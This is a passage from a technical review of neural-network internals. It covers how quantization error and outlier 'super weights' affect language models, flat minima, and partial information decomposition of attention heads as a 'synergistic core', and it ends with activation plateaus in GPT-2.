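$$s = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}.$$

Each weight moves to the nearest level. The error is at most $s/2$, and its typical size (the root mean square) is $s/\sqrt{12}$. If the weights follow a bell curve, a group of 128 usually spans about 5.2 standard deviations, which gives these errors:

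| Bits per weight | Levels | Typical error, as a share of the weights' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 21% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |

An error of 10% in every weight can cause a much smaller error in the result, because each neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs. If 1,000 equal products have the same sign, their sum is 1,000 times one product. The rounding errors are a mix of positive and negative and mostly cancel, so they add up to only about 32 times one error, and the sum is wrong by about 0.3%. Real products also partly cancel, so the percentage error shrinks less than in this example.

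Errors in the same direction do not cancel. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (2026) describes this problem in training too, where random rounding errors average out over a batch of text but a consistent bias can compound across layers and training steps.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, rounding the weights to 8 bits removed almost no stored knowledge, even in models that held their full 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight has enough capacity for 2 bits of knowledge, but the models had not stored their knowledge in a form that fit the 16 values such a weight can take. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding package, and another might have preserved more.

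### Why a few outliers matter so much

The estimates in the table assume that no weight is far larger than the rest. Suppose 127 weights in a group lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and the last one is 1.0. With 4 bits, this outlier widens the gap between levels from 0.013 to 0.073, leaving only four levels for the other 127 weights. Their squared error becomes about 30 times as large. *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (2026) derives the general rule that outliers affect rounding error quadratically.

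*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracked one unusually large weight in Pythia-70m during training. After 5,000 steps, it was about 10 times as large as the 99th percentile of the weights around it, and by the end of training it was 14 times as large.

A few of these outliers are also essential to the model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set a handful of known "super weights" to zero in five models. In OLMo-7B, this raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, which means that predicting the next token became as hard as guessing among 42,024 equally likely tokens. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell much less, from 73% to 60%, because a model that can no longer write can still choose the likeliest of four answers.

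A weight's importance depends on the product of the weight and its input, not on the weight's size alone. When the same paper chose weights only by size in five other models, zeroing them had no measurable effect. Super weights multiply the largest activations in the network, including the huge first-token activation that caused the entropy dip in the middle layers. An input 1,000 times larger than usual makes the effect of any error in the weights that multiply it 1,000 times larger.

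*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) shows this amplification in Llama-2-7B. The compression method reproduced the super weight but spread part of it onto neighbouring weights that should have been near zero. The large activation then amplified those small errors, and this one column of weights caused 0.020 of the 0.067 total increase in loss. Keeping four such columns at 16 bits adds only 0.00003 bits per weight, averaged over the model.

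*LegoLM* (2026) tested weight sharing by replacing weights with values from a small shared set. Replacing every weight in Mistral-7B made its score more than 10,000 times worse, but leaving the most extreme 1% unchanged made it only 0.03% worse. The method differs from ordinary rounding, and the result is weak evidence of how much precision the other 99% need for rare facts.

Large activations cause a similar problem when developers round activations as well as weights. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a few extreme values can determine the shared scale and leave little resolution for the rest. *LLM.int8()* (2022) avoided this by keeping features of magnitude 6 or more at higher precision, which prevented the damage from 8-bit rounding in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

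Outliers may be avoidable. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces them to the softmax in the attention heads, which forces each head's attention weights to sum to one, and concludes that the outliers act as hidden scaling factors. Models with an explicit scaling factor did not need the outliers and were easier to compress.

### Does more training make rounding worse?

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) and *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that rounding harms a model more the more text it has trained on for its size. This fits the idea that models tolerate rounding because they have spare capacity, since a model that has learned more should have less left. The second paper instead proposes that the weights of a well-trained model have settled into a narrow range and rounding pushes them out of it.

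In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that these studies mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of data. The learning rate sets the size of each training update, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. They found similar patterns in other open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

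They also trained their own models with 160 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had decayed, rounding did about the same damage however much text the model had been trained on. Of two models with similar loss before rounding, the one trained with the higher peak learning rate was damaged less. Averaging weights from several points in training also helped, and with 3-bit weights it gave a lower loss than reducing the learning rate.

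The amount of data still seems to matter for very small models trained on a lot of text. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 60 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits did more damage to models trained on more text, including among runs that lowered the learning rate over the same final share of training. The experiment with 160 million parameters used at most 625 tokens per parameter.

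Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160m. These are some of the results:

| Training step | Perplexity before rounding | Increase with 4 bits | Increase with 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.1 | 6.8% | 0.04% |
| 70,000 | 33.7 | 11.4% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 47.0% | 0.20% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 517.1% | 0.79% |

Outliers do not explain the late increase, because a standard measure of outlier weights fell over the last third of training. Armstrong argues that the increase began when the model stopped improving and was not triggered by the falling learning rate. But the learning rate fell from 57% to 10% of its maximum between steps 70,000 and 143,000, so we can't separate the two causes using this training run alone.

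### Models trained with few bits

Some developers now train with low precision from the start, so that the weights can adapt to the values the format can represent. Thinking Machines Lab used 4-bit numbers in the expert layers of Inkling 2 Small whenever the model made predictions, from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. The company knows of no larger model trained this way. It used 8-bit numbers to compute the weight updates, a step that is more sensitive to bias. The 4-bit format takes 4.5 bits per value because each group of 16 values also needs an 8-bit scale.

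*TernaryLM* (2026) trained a 132-million-parameter model whose weights can take only three values. Each weight holds at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so the model can't store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter however well it is trained. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) trained models of 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters with low-precision weights and described their loss with a formula in which using fewer bits per weight has an effect like using fewer parameters.

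Labels such as "1-bit" can be misleading. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* guide lists versions of that 35-billion-parameter model from 1-bit to 8-bit, but the smallest needs 9.8 GB of memory, which is more than 2 bits per parameter.

### Spare capacity or flat minima?

"Spare capacity" can mean that a model has room for more facts, or that its weights have more digits than it needs. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no room for more facts still lost almost nothing when their weights were rounded to 8 bits, so tolerance to 8-bit rounding does not depend on unfilled memory. The last digits of the weights evidently carried little information about the facts.

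A flat minimum is a way of describing the same surplus of digits. Training moves the weights towards a low point of the loss, and the shape of the surrounding valley determines how much a small error costs. If $\Delta$ is the error in all the weights $\theta$ and $H$ is the matrix of curvatures (second derivatives) of the loss, then near the low point

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta + \Delta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta.$$

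Independent random errors with variance $\sigma^2$ raise the loss on average by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the sum of its curvatures along all the weights. The same rounding error therefore raises the loss less at a flatter minimum, so the weights can be specified with fewer digits.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In their 160-million-parameter model, the summed curvature stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell. The damage from rounding followed much the same pattern. Higher learning rates led to larger rounding errors but also to flatter valleys, and the loss after rounding was lower.

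Watts and colleagues deliberately increased flatness by training with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small harmful change. Among models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, this reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding two- to threefold in the longest runs. It also made the models more tolerant of random noise in their weights. In OLMo-2-1B, using the method for a final 50 billion tokens of training reduced the loss of benchmark performance under 4-bit rounding by 40%. Before rounding, the two versions had scored almost the same, 42.9 and 43.2.

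*When Flat Minima Fail* reports no measurements of curvature, despite its title. The formula for flat minima nearly predicts its rounding results without assuming that the weights clash specifically with the 4-bit levels. Armstrong infers that the weights had drifted into such a clash, because 8-bit rounding barely affected the model. In the formula, the rise in loss is proportional to the square of the gap between rounding levels. An 8-bit gap is 1/17 the size of a 4-bit gap, so 8-bit rounding should raise the loss 1/289 as much. At the last checkpoint, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by 1.82 (the natural logarithm of 6.17, the factor by which perplexity grew). Dividing by 289 gives 0.0063, or a 0.6% rise in perplexity, and the measured rise was 0.79%. The 8-bit test used one scale for a whole row of weights instead of one per 128, which could account for the difference.

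Unfilled memory could still help with 4-bit rounding. Models given sharpness-aware training sometimes had a slightly higher loss before rounding, so they may have stored less, but nobody measured how many bits they held. An experiment could settle this by training models of one size on different numbers of random strings, from a small fraction of their capacity to all of it, with and without sharpness-aware training. If fuller models lose more from rounding than emptier ones with the same curvature, unfilled memory contributes. If the loss from rounding varies with curvature among equally full models, flatness has a separate effect. The experiment would have to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights, because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can change a network's curvature without changing its output.

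## Shared and joint information between attention heads

Rounding changes every weight slightly, whereas deleting an attention head removes everything it contributes. Other heads may carry the same information, or their output may be of little use without the deleted head. Mutual information measures how much information two heads provide together, but it doesn't distinguish information present in both from information available only by combining them. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, measures these separately.

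### Four kinds of information

*A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano et al., 2022) uses a person's two eyes to explain unique, redundant and synergistic information. Each eye provides unique information about an edge of the visual field that the other can't see. Both eyes see an object's colour, so that information is redundant. Information about depth is synergistic because it comes from comparing the two images, and closing either eye removes it.

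Suppose that two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, carry information about a target $Y$. The redundant part (Red), the unique part of each source (Un) and the synergistic part (Syn) satisfy

$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2,$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Researchers can measure the three quantities on the left, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. They therefore have to define one of the unknowns separately, usually redundancy.

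In simple cases the equations are enough to determine the parts, provided that no part can be negative. If both sources are copies of a fair coin toss $Y$, each provides 1 bit about $Y$, and so do both together. Neither source adds anything to the other, so $\text{Un}_1$, $\text{Un}_2$ and Syn are zero, and the 1 bit is redundant. If the sources are instead two independent fair coin tosses, and $Y$ is 1 exactly when they differ (exclusive-or), either toss alone leaves $Y$ at 50:50 and provides 0 bits. The two together determine $Y$, so all of the information, 1 bit, is synergistic.

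The equations no longer settle the matter if $Y$ is simply the results of both coins. Each coin provides 1 bit and the two provide 2 bits. The natural answer is 1 unique bit each, but 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy also satisfy all three equations. A common definition, minimum mutual information, gives this second answer:

$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

The formula compares how much information the two sources provide, but doesn't check whether it is the same information. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) call it the standard choice for normally distributed variables and an upper bound on redundancy for other variables.

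The amount of synergy depends on how it is defined. If $Y$ is 1 only when both coins show heads, minimum mutual information gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through a definition based on privacy, which measures how much someone could reveal about $Y$ without revealing anything about either coin alone. The most informative option is to reveal whether the coins match, which provides 0.31 bits about $Y$. No definition can have every property researchers want, because some of those properties contradict each other.

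### Robust copies and fragile combinations

Redundancy protects information from noise, whereas synergy makes it more vulnerable. For example, if noise flips each bit 10% of the time, the repetition code reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If the message is instead whether the sum of three separate bits is odd or even, flipping any one bit changes the answer, and the same noise makes it wrong 24% of the time. Losing one of the three bits destroys the message completely.

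Riedl and Rosas argue that, in return, synergy makes better use of a limited number of parts, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. For example, ten bits have 1,013 combinations of two or more. But these combinations can't all vary independently, since ten bits hold at most 10 bits of information.

### Information that persists over time

A brain region or an attention head has no single target. Its activity changes from moment to moment, and so does that of its neighbours. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, extended the method to such systems. They start from the information that the present state of two parts, $U$ and $V$, carries about their next state,

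$$I(U_t, V_t;\; U_{t+1}, V_{t+1}).$$

Each of the four kinds of information at one step can turn into any of the four at the next, which gives sixteen terms. For instance, information that only one part holds may become available from both. Ordinary information theory and the original decomposition give only fifteen equations, so one more definition is again needed. The usual one extends minimum mutual information to two time steps.

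Two of the sixteen terms matter here. Persistent redundancy is information that each part carries on its own, both now and at the next step, as when two coins always match and never change. Persistent synergy is information that the parts carry only in combination, both now and at the next step. In an example from Mediano and colleagues, two coins get new random values at every step, but whether they match never changes. Neither coin's current value predicts either coin's next value, but the two current values together predict whether the coins will match at the next step. This system has 1 bit of persistent synergy, and the other fifteen terms are zero.

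### The synergistic core of the brain

Luppi and colleagues divided the brain into 232 regions and used fMRI scans of 100 people at rest to estimate persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of regions. They averaged each region's values over its pairs, ranked the regions once by synergy and once by redundancy, and subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

Brain regions that handle sight, touch and movement ranked as more redundant. The association cortex, which combines information from many sources and takes part in memory, social thinking and planning, ranked as more synergistic. Redundant interactions formed a network of modules with strong internal ties, while synergistic interactions formed a network that connected distant regions more efficiently. According to *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent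 dynamics*, the share of synergistic interactions was higher in humans than in macaques, while the share of redundant ones was similar in both species.

Luppi and colleagues interpret the pattern as a compromise. An animal needs its senses and its control over movement to survive, so these functions need robust copies, while complex thought must combine information.

### The same pattern in language models

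In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with attention heads instead of brain regions and generated tokens instead of time. They wrote ten prompts for each of six kinds of task: correcting grammar, naming parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social situations. The model generated 100 tokens for each prompt, and they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head.

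They estimated persistent synergy and redundancy for all pairs of heads and computed the same rank difference. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the average rank difference was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the first and last. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern, but there they analyzed experts instead of heads. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in a layer and sends each token through a few of them. As in the brain, the synergistic network was more efficient overall and the redundant network was more modular.

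The pattern comes from training, not from the transformer architecture alone. In Pythia-1B, the earliest checkpoints showed no order across layers, and the curve formed gradually during training.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a similar concentration in the middle layers of three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used the same measure of head activity, recorded while the models answered ten school mathematics questions. When they measured MLP blocks instead of heads, synergy increased gradually towards the later middle layers, without the pronounced peak. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had left out MLP blocks, which they name as a limitation.

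Zhang and colleagues also tested for integration more directly by giving the models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule, ABBA, in different words. The rule can't be identified from any single word. A classifier trained on one vocabulary recognised the rules in the other best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to read. This is good evidence that middle layers represent relations between tokens, but it does not show that the information is spread jointly over several heads, because a single head could compute and carry the rule.

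### Damaging and retraining the core

To test whether the synergistic heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then deleted heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the intact and damaged versions of each model. Both versions predicted the next token of the same text, which the intact version had written, so an early mistake by the damaged version could not change the text used for later predictions. In all four models, deleting the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than deleting heads in random order.

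In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads and gave the models competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to randomly chosen heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they deleted heads in Gemma 3 12B.

Both results fit the idea that synergy is fragile and redundancy robust, but layer depth could explain them more simply. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while a random selection includes heads from every depth. The middle layers may matter more in mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy, although other studies have deleted some of them with little loss of performance. A fairer comparison would use synergistic and redundant heads from the same layers.

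In the third test, which was about learning, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics but updated only half of its heads: the most synergistic, the most redundant or a random half. They ran each version five times. Under reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct solutions, training the synergistic half gave the best results. They measured the size of this advantage with Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a correction for small samples. It was about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half.

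A $g$ of 5 means that the groups hardly overlap, but the gain in accuracy may still be small. If repeated runs typically vary by half a percentage point, the gain is less than 3 points. With five runs per group, a $g$ of 1.4 is only just significant (p is about 0.04 in a standard t-test), so the advantage over the random half is much less certain than the advantage over the redundant half.

Under supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training mainly leads to memorising, which any head can do, and that reinforcement learning leads to general skills, which need integration. But the two kinds of training used different datasets, so the training method may not be the only cause. Other work does connect synergy with flexible learning. *Synergistic information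 supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* reports that synergy increased as networks learned more varied tasks, and that tasks that required integrating several sources depended on synergistic neurons.

### One number per head

The length of a head's output is a very coarse summary of it, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. A head that writes one vector for singular subjects and another of equal length for plural ones would appear constant. Two heads whose outputs are both longer at punctuation marks would appear redundant even if they wrote completely different information there.

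A coarse summary can also create synergy. Suppose that one head carries two separate bits, $A$ and $B$, a second head carries only $B$, and the target is whether $A$ and $B$ differ. The first head alone determines the target, so the information is unique to it. If the recording captures only $A$ from the first head, neither record alone provides information about the target but both together determine it, so the same two heads appear to have 1 bit of synergy.

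Ranking the heads discards still more information. For example, if three heads have 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 bits of synergy and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 bits of redundancy, the first ranks highest for synergy and lowest for redundancy. It therefore counts as the most synergistic head, although its redundancy is about 17 times its synergy. The curves in Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' paper show where synergy is high compared with other heads, but not whether it exceeds redundancy anywhere. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the amounts themselves.

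### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

The definition of redundancy causes a more serious problem. If two independent heads each hold a random bit that never changes, together they carry 2 bits about their next state. A sensible decomposition would assign 1 bit to each head as unique information that stays in that head.

Minimum mutual information gives 2 bits of persistent synergy instead. It also finds the two unique bits, as well as 1 bit that goes from redundant to synergistic and 1 bit that goes the other way. Four other terms are then −1 bit each, which brings the total back to 2. The error is the same as for the two separate coins, but it now occurs twice, once for the present and once for the future. In general, two unrelated heads $U$ and $V$ get a persistent synergy of

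$$2\,\min\{I(U_t; U_{t+1}),\; I(V_t; V_{t+1})\},$$

while their persistent redundancy is zero because neither predicts the other. A head whose activity changes slowly and independently of other heads will therefore score as highly synergistic.

Zhang and colleagues give exactly this definition for their scores. Riedl and Rosas state that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also used minimum mutual information, and Rosas co-wrote both papers. But the methods section of the Urbina-Rodriguez paper gives Williams and Beer's older formula, which also assigns 1 bit of redundancy to two separate coins.

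The synergistic core might thus consist partly of heads with steady, independent activity. Heads in the first and last layers could be responding to the current token, which changes at every step and affects many heads at once, while heads in the middle layers respond to slower-changing properties such as the topic. The comparison with untrained models does not rule this out, because training also changes how steady each head's activity is. The heads could still be important and the ablation results would stand, but those results would not be evidence about joint information.

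Researchers could settle the question with a null model. They could shift one head's record by, say, 30 tokens relative to the other's and recalculate the synergy. The shift leaves each head's own steadiness almost intact but breaks the connection between the two heads. Only the synergy above this baseline would count as joint. Riedl and Rosas recommend a similar control for time series, shuffling whole blocks of the record, and note that pairwise rankings of heads need a null model.

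### Noise can reverse the balance

Even when two sources work together, the balance between synergy and redundancy depends on how noisy the target is. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a target that is the average of two correlated sources plus noise. Each source has a variance of 20, and their correlation is 0.5. The table uses minimum mutual information, and only the noise changes between rows.

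| Variance of the noise | Total information | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 0.88 bits | 1.12 bits |
| 10 | 0.66 bits | 0.43 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 0.10 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.03 bits |

The sources contribute to the target in the same way throughout, but the system goes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. Dividing by the total does not remove this shift, since the synergistic share still falls from 56% to 26%. Two layers of a language model could differ in the same way just because one is noisier.

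Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each system with random ones that carry the same total information. Their procedure generates many random systems, adjusts the noise in each until the totals match, and decomposes the information in all of them. The result is a percentile. Synergy at the 90th percentile, for example, is higher than in 90% of the random systems. Neither study of attention heads made this comparison.

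The example also shows that simple addition can produce synergy. The target is a weighted sum, and at low noise more than half of the information about it is synergistic. Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so transformers compute sums of this kind throughout. Synergy between two heads therefore does not imply that the model combines their information in any way more elaborate than addition.

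### Pairs and larger groups

Both studies measured heads in pairs, which can miss information that only a larger group carries. For example, if a target depends on whether the sum of three bits is odd, no pair of the bits reveals anything about it. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* describes synergistic groups of brain regions that ordinary measures of the connection between two regions cannot detect.

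A full decomposition quickly becomes impossible for larger groups. The number of parts rises from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and nearly 8 million for six. Researchers instead calculate a single value for the balance between synergy and redundancy in a group, or decompose many small groups and average the results.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) extended the analysis from pairs of heads to triples, in the first layer of models including GPT-2 and BERT. Each triple's score is the information that all three heads share minus the sum of what each pair shares. Three copies of a bit share 2 bits in total, but each of the three pairs shares 1 bit, so the triple scores −1 and counts as redundant. If any two of three bits determine the third but no pair shares information, the three share 1 bit, so the triple scores +1 and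 counts as synergistic. Every triple of heads had a negative score. This agrees with Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that the first layers are redundant, but testing the synergistic core would require triples from the middle layers.

### What a claim of emergence should require

Researchers often call a capability emergent, or attribute it to synergy, without a definition that others could check. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), for example, uses the term "synergy" loosely. In models that process both images and text, it calls the heads that don't fit its other types "synergy heads", and it notes that its synergy score is not a true measure of synergy.

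Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. With this common criterion, evidence could refute a claim of emergence, and researchers could compare claims about attention heads, teams of AI agents and people working with AI.

In one experiment, ten AI agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Synergy and redundancy together predicted how well a group did, but neither did alone. To do well, the agents had to pursue the same goal and take different roles.

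Riedl and Rosas don't want to replace simpler measures, which are easier to calculate. They consider the decomposition useful even when nobody can compute it in full, because it shows what a simpler measure mixes together. They also ask researchers to report the choices behind every estimate, including the parts, the target, the time step, the definition of redundancy and the null model. Researchers should then repeat the analysis, they say, with a second definition of redundancy that could give a different result.

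Riedl and Rosas present the synergistic core as one of their main examples, but it does not clearly meet their criterion. The target in that study is the heads' own future activity, not the answer to a task. The ablations measure how important the heads are to the task, but not whether their information is joint. A stronger test would use the correct answer as the target and calculate how much information two heads together provide about it that neither provides alone.

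### Decompositions with an answer as the target

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, used a target of this kind for whole models. The target was the model's choice among several answers, and the sources were an image and a question about it. To measure what one source provides alone, they replaced the other with noise. Their definition of redundancy treats two separate coins as unique information.

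Across 26 models, redundancy and the information unique to the image were consistently small. Tasks differed mostly in the synergy between image and text. Synergy was high for general questions about pictures and for a test of whether models report objects that are not there. It was much lower for medical images, where the models relied more on the text alone. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy developed mainly during the stage of training on following instructions about images. These results concern a model's inputs, so they do not show which heads combine the image and text.

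Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, applied the method to written reasoning. One source is the current step of a worked answer, the other is everything before it, and the target is the final answer. A step that computes something new should add unique or synergistic information, while one that repeats an earlier calculation should be redundant. Their index for a step is

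$$\text{Red} - \eta\,\max\{\text{Un}_{\text{step}},\, \text{Syn}\},$$

with $\eta$ at least 1, so it is positive only when redundancy outweighs both of the other contributions. To estimate the parts, they turn each step into a vector and sort the vectors into a limited number of groups.

On PRMBench, a benchmark that labels redundant reasoning steps, the index identified these steps more than 10 percentage points more accurately than measures based on text similarity or total information gain. Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in whole answers to school mathematics questions. Longer answers tended to have more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Some of that correlation may exist only because longer answers have more steps that could be repetitive.

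The count was also useful for choosing training data. Halder and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of worked answers with different average levels of repetition. Another language model rated the reasoning as more efficient when the training answers were less repetitive (a correlation of −0.97 between repetition and efficiency), and accuracy stayed nearly the same.

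## Plateaus around real activations

To see what happens to an error, researchers change an activation by increasing amounts and measure the output. A spectrum or an information decomposition can't show this because it describes activations as the model computes them. If the later layers correct small errors, the output should hardly change until the disturbance becomes too large. A graph of the output against the size of the disturbance would then start with a flat stretch, which researchers call an activation plateau.

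### Rotating an activation

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, looked for plateaus in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. They gave it ten-token extracts from web pages and changed the last token's activation after the first layer. To keep the activation $x$ at the same length, they rotated it:

$$x(\theta) = \cos\theta\; x + \sin\theta\,\lVert x\rVert\, u.$$

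Here $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $x$. An angle of 0° leaves the activation unchanged, and 180° negates it. At each angle, they measured the KL divergence between the new prediction and the original one.

The prediction barely changed until a real activation was rotated by about 40°. This is a large disturbance, since it moves the activation by 68% of its length. When the starting point was a random vector instead, the prediction began to change immediately.

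Heimersheim and Mendel had expected plateaus based on the theory of superposition. Perhaps 100 of 20,000 features are active, and a push in a random direction spreads thinly over all 20,000. Activations at this point in the model have a length of about 56, so rotating one by 40° pushes it sideways by 36. If the direction of that push is uniformly random, it changes the reading along a typical feature by only $36/\sqrt{768} = 1.3$. If each feature has to pass a threshold to turn on, like the one the negative $b$ creates in the toy networks, the push may not turn any of them on.

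Part of the flatness comes from the KL divergence, which starts out flat at its minimum of zero for any model. If two tokens are equally likely, raising one token's score by 0.5, 1 and 2 gives divergences of 0.04, 0.17 and 0.63 bits. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a step-like curve even when the activation was changed after the last layer, where no later layer could correct the change. The contrast between real and random starting points needs another explanation, since KL divergence is used to measure both.

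Giglemiani and colleagues prefer to measure how far the final layer's activation moves. Within the plateau, this distance grows slowly and linearly with the size of the disturbance, and beyond it the distance rises steeply. The later layers therefore dampen a small disturbance without removing it completely. This fits the finding that different prompts always keep different activations.

### Choosing a fair random baseline

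A random starting point has to resemble a real activation, or the comparison shows only that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unfamiliar inputs. The simplest random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, and it does not resemble a real activation. For example, if the variance of real activations along the $n$th strongest of 768 components is proportional to $1/n$, the ten strongest components hold 41% of the variance. A uniformly random direction has on average only 1.3% of its squared length in those ten components.

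The same problem affects the direction of the push. Heimersheim and Mendel found GPT-2 much less sensitive to pushes in uniformly random directions, so they drew their random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Even these vectors differ from real activations, which probably form clusters. Suppose activations are always at −1 or +1 on some axis, and both values are equally common. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 38% of its samples between −0.5 and 0.5, where none of the activations lie.

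### A weakened claim about sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that pushing one real activation towards another changed the output earlier than pushing it towards a matched random vector. They reasoned that the difference between two real activations is concentrated in a few features and so passes those features' thresholds sooner.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from $x$ to another activation $y$ is $y - x$, so pushing $x$ along it removes some of $x$ as well as adding some of $y$. They instead used $y_1 - y_2$, the difference between two unrelated activations, and did the same with pairs of matched random vectors. On about 2 million tokens, pushes that subtracted the original activation did more damage, whether the other vector was real or random. When the original activation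 was not subtracted, real and random directions had almost the same effect.

Rotating the activation has the same problem, because a 40° turn also shrinks the component along the original direction by 23%. Heimersheim later wrote in a note added to the first report that he was less confident in the claim about directions. The criticism applies less to the claim about plateaus, because that claim is based on comparing starting points.

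However, the new baseline also changes where the path leads. A path from $x$ towards $y$ reaches a real activation, which has its own plateau and prediction, while adding more and more of $y_1 - y_2$ to $x$ generally does not lead to any real activation. The earlier difference may therefore have come partly from approaching a second plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, have since found better evidence that feature directions are special by comparing them with mixtures of two feature directions.

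Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harms predictions much more than moving it equally far in a uniformly random direction. Some researchers had called these reconstruction errors pathological. The harm was mostly ordinary compared with Lee and Heimersheim's new baselines, although the match varied between layers.

### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what lies between two plateaus. They took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, $A$ and $B$, and moved from one to the other in a straight line. If $F$ stands for the rest of the model, the change in its final activation is

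$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. They divided this by $d(1)$, so every curve ends at 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with the last word changed to "in". The most likely next tokens are "quiet" and "a", respectively. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair stayed low, jumped once and then levelled off, as if the path crossed a single border between two stable regions. The curve was nearly straight for "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same text with the last word changed to "dust". Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts share a region.

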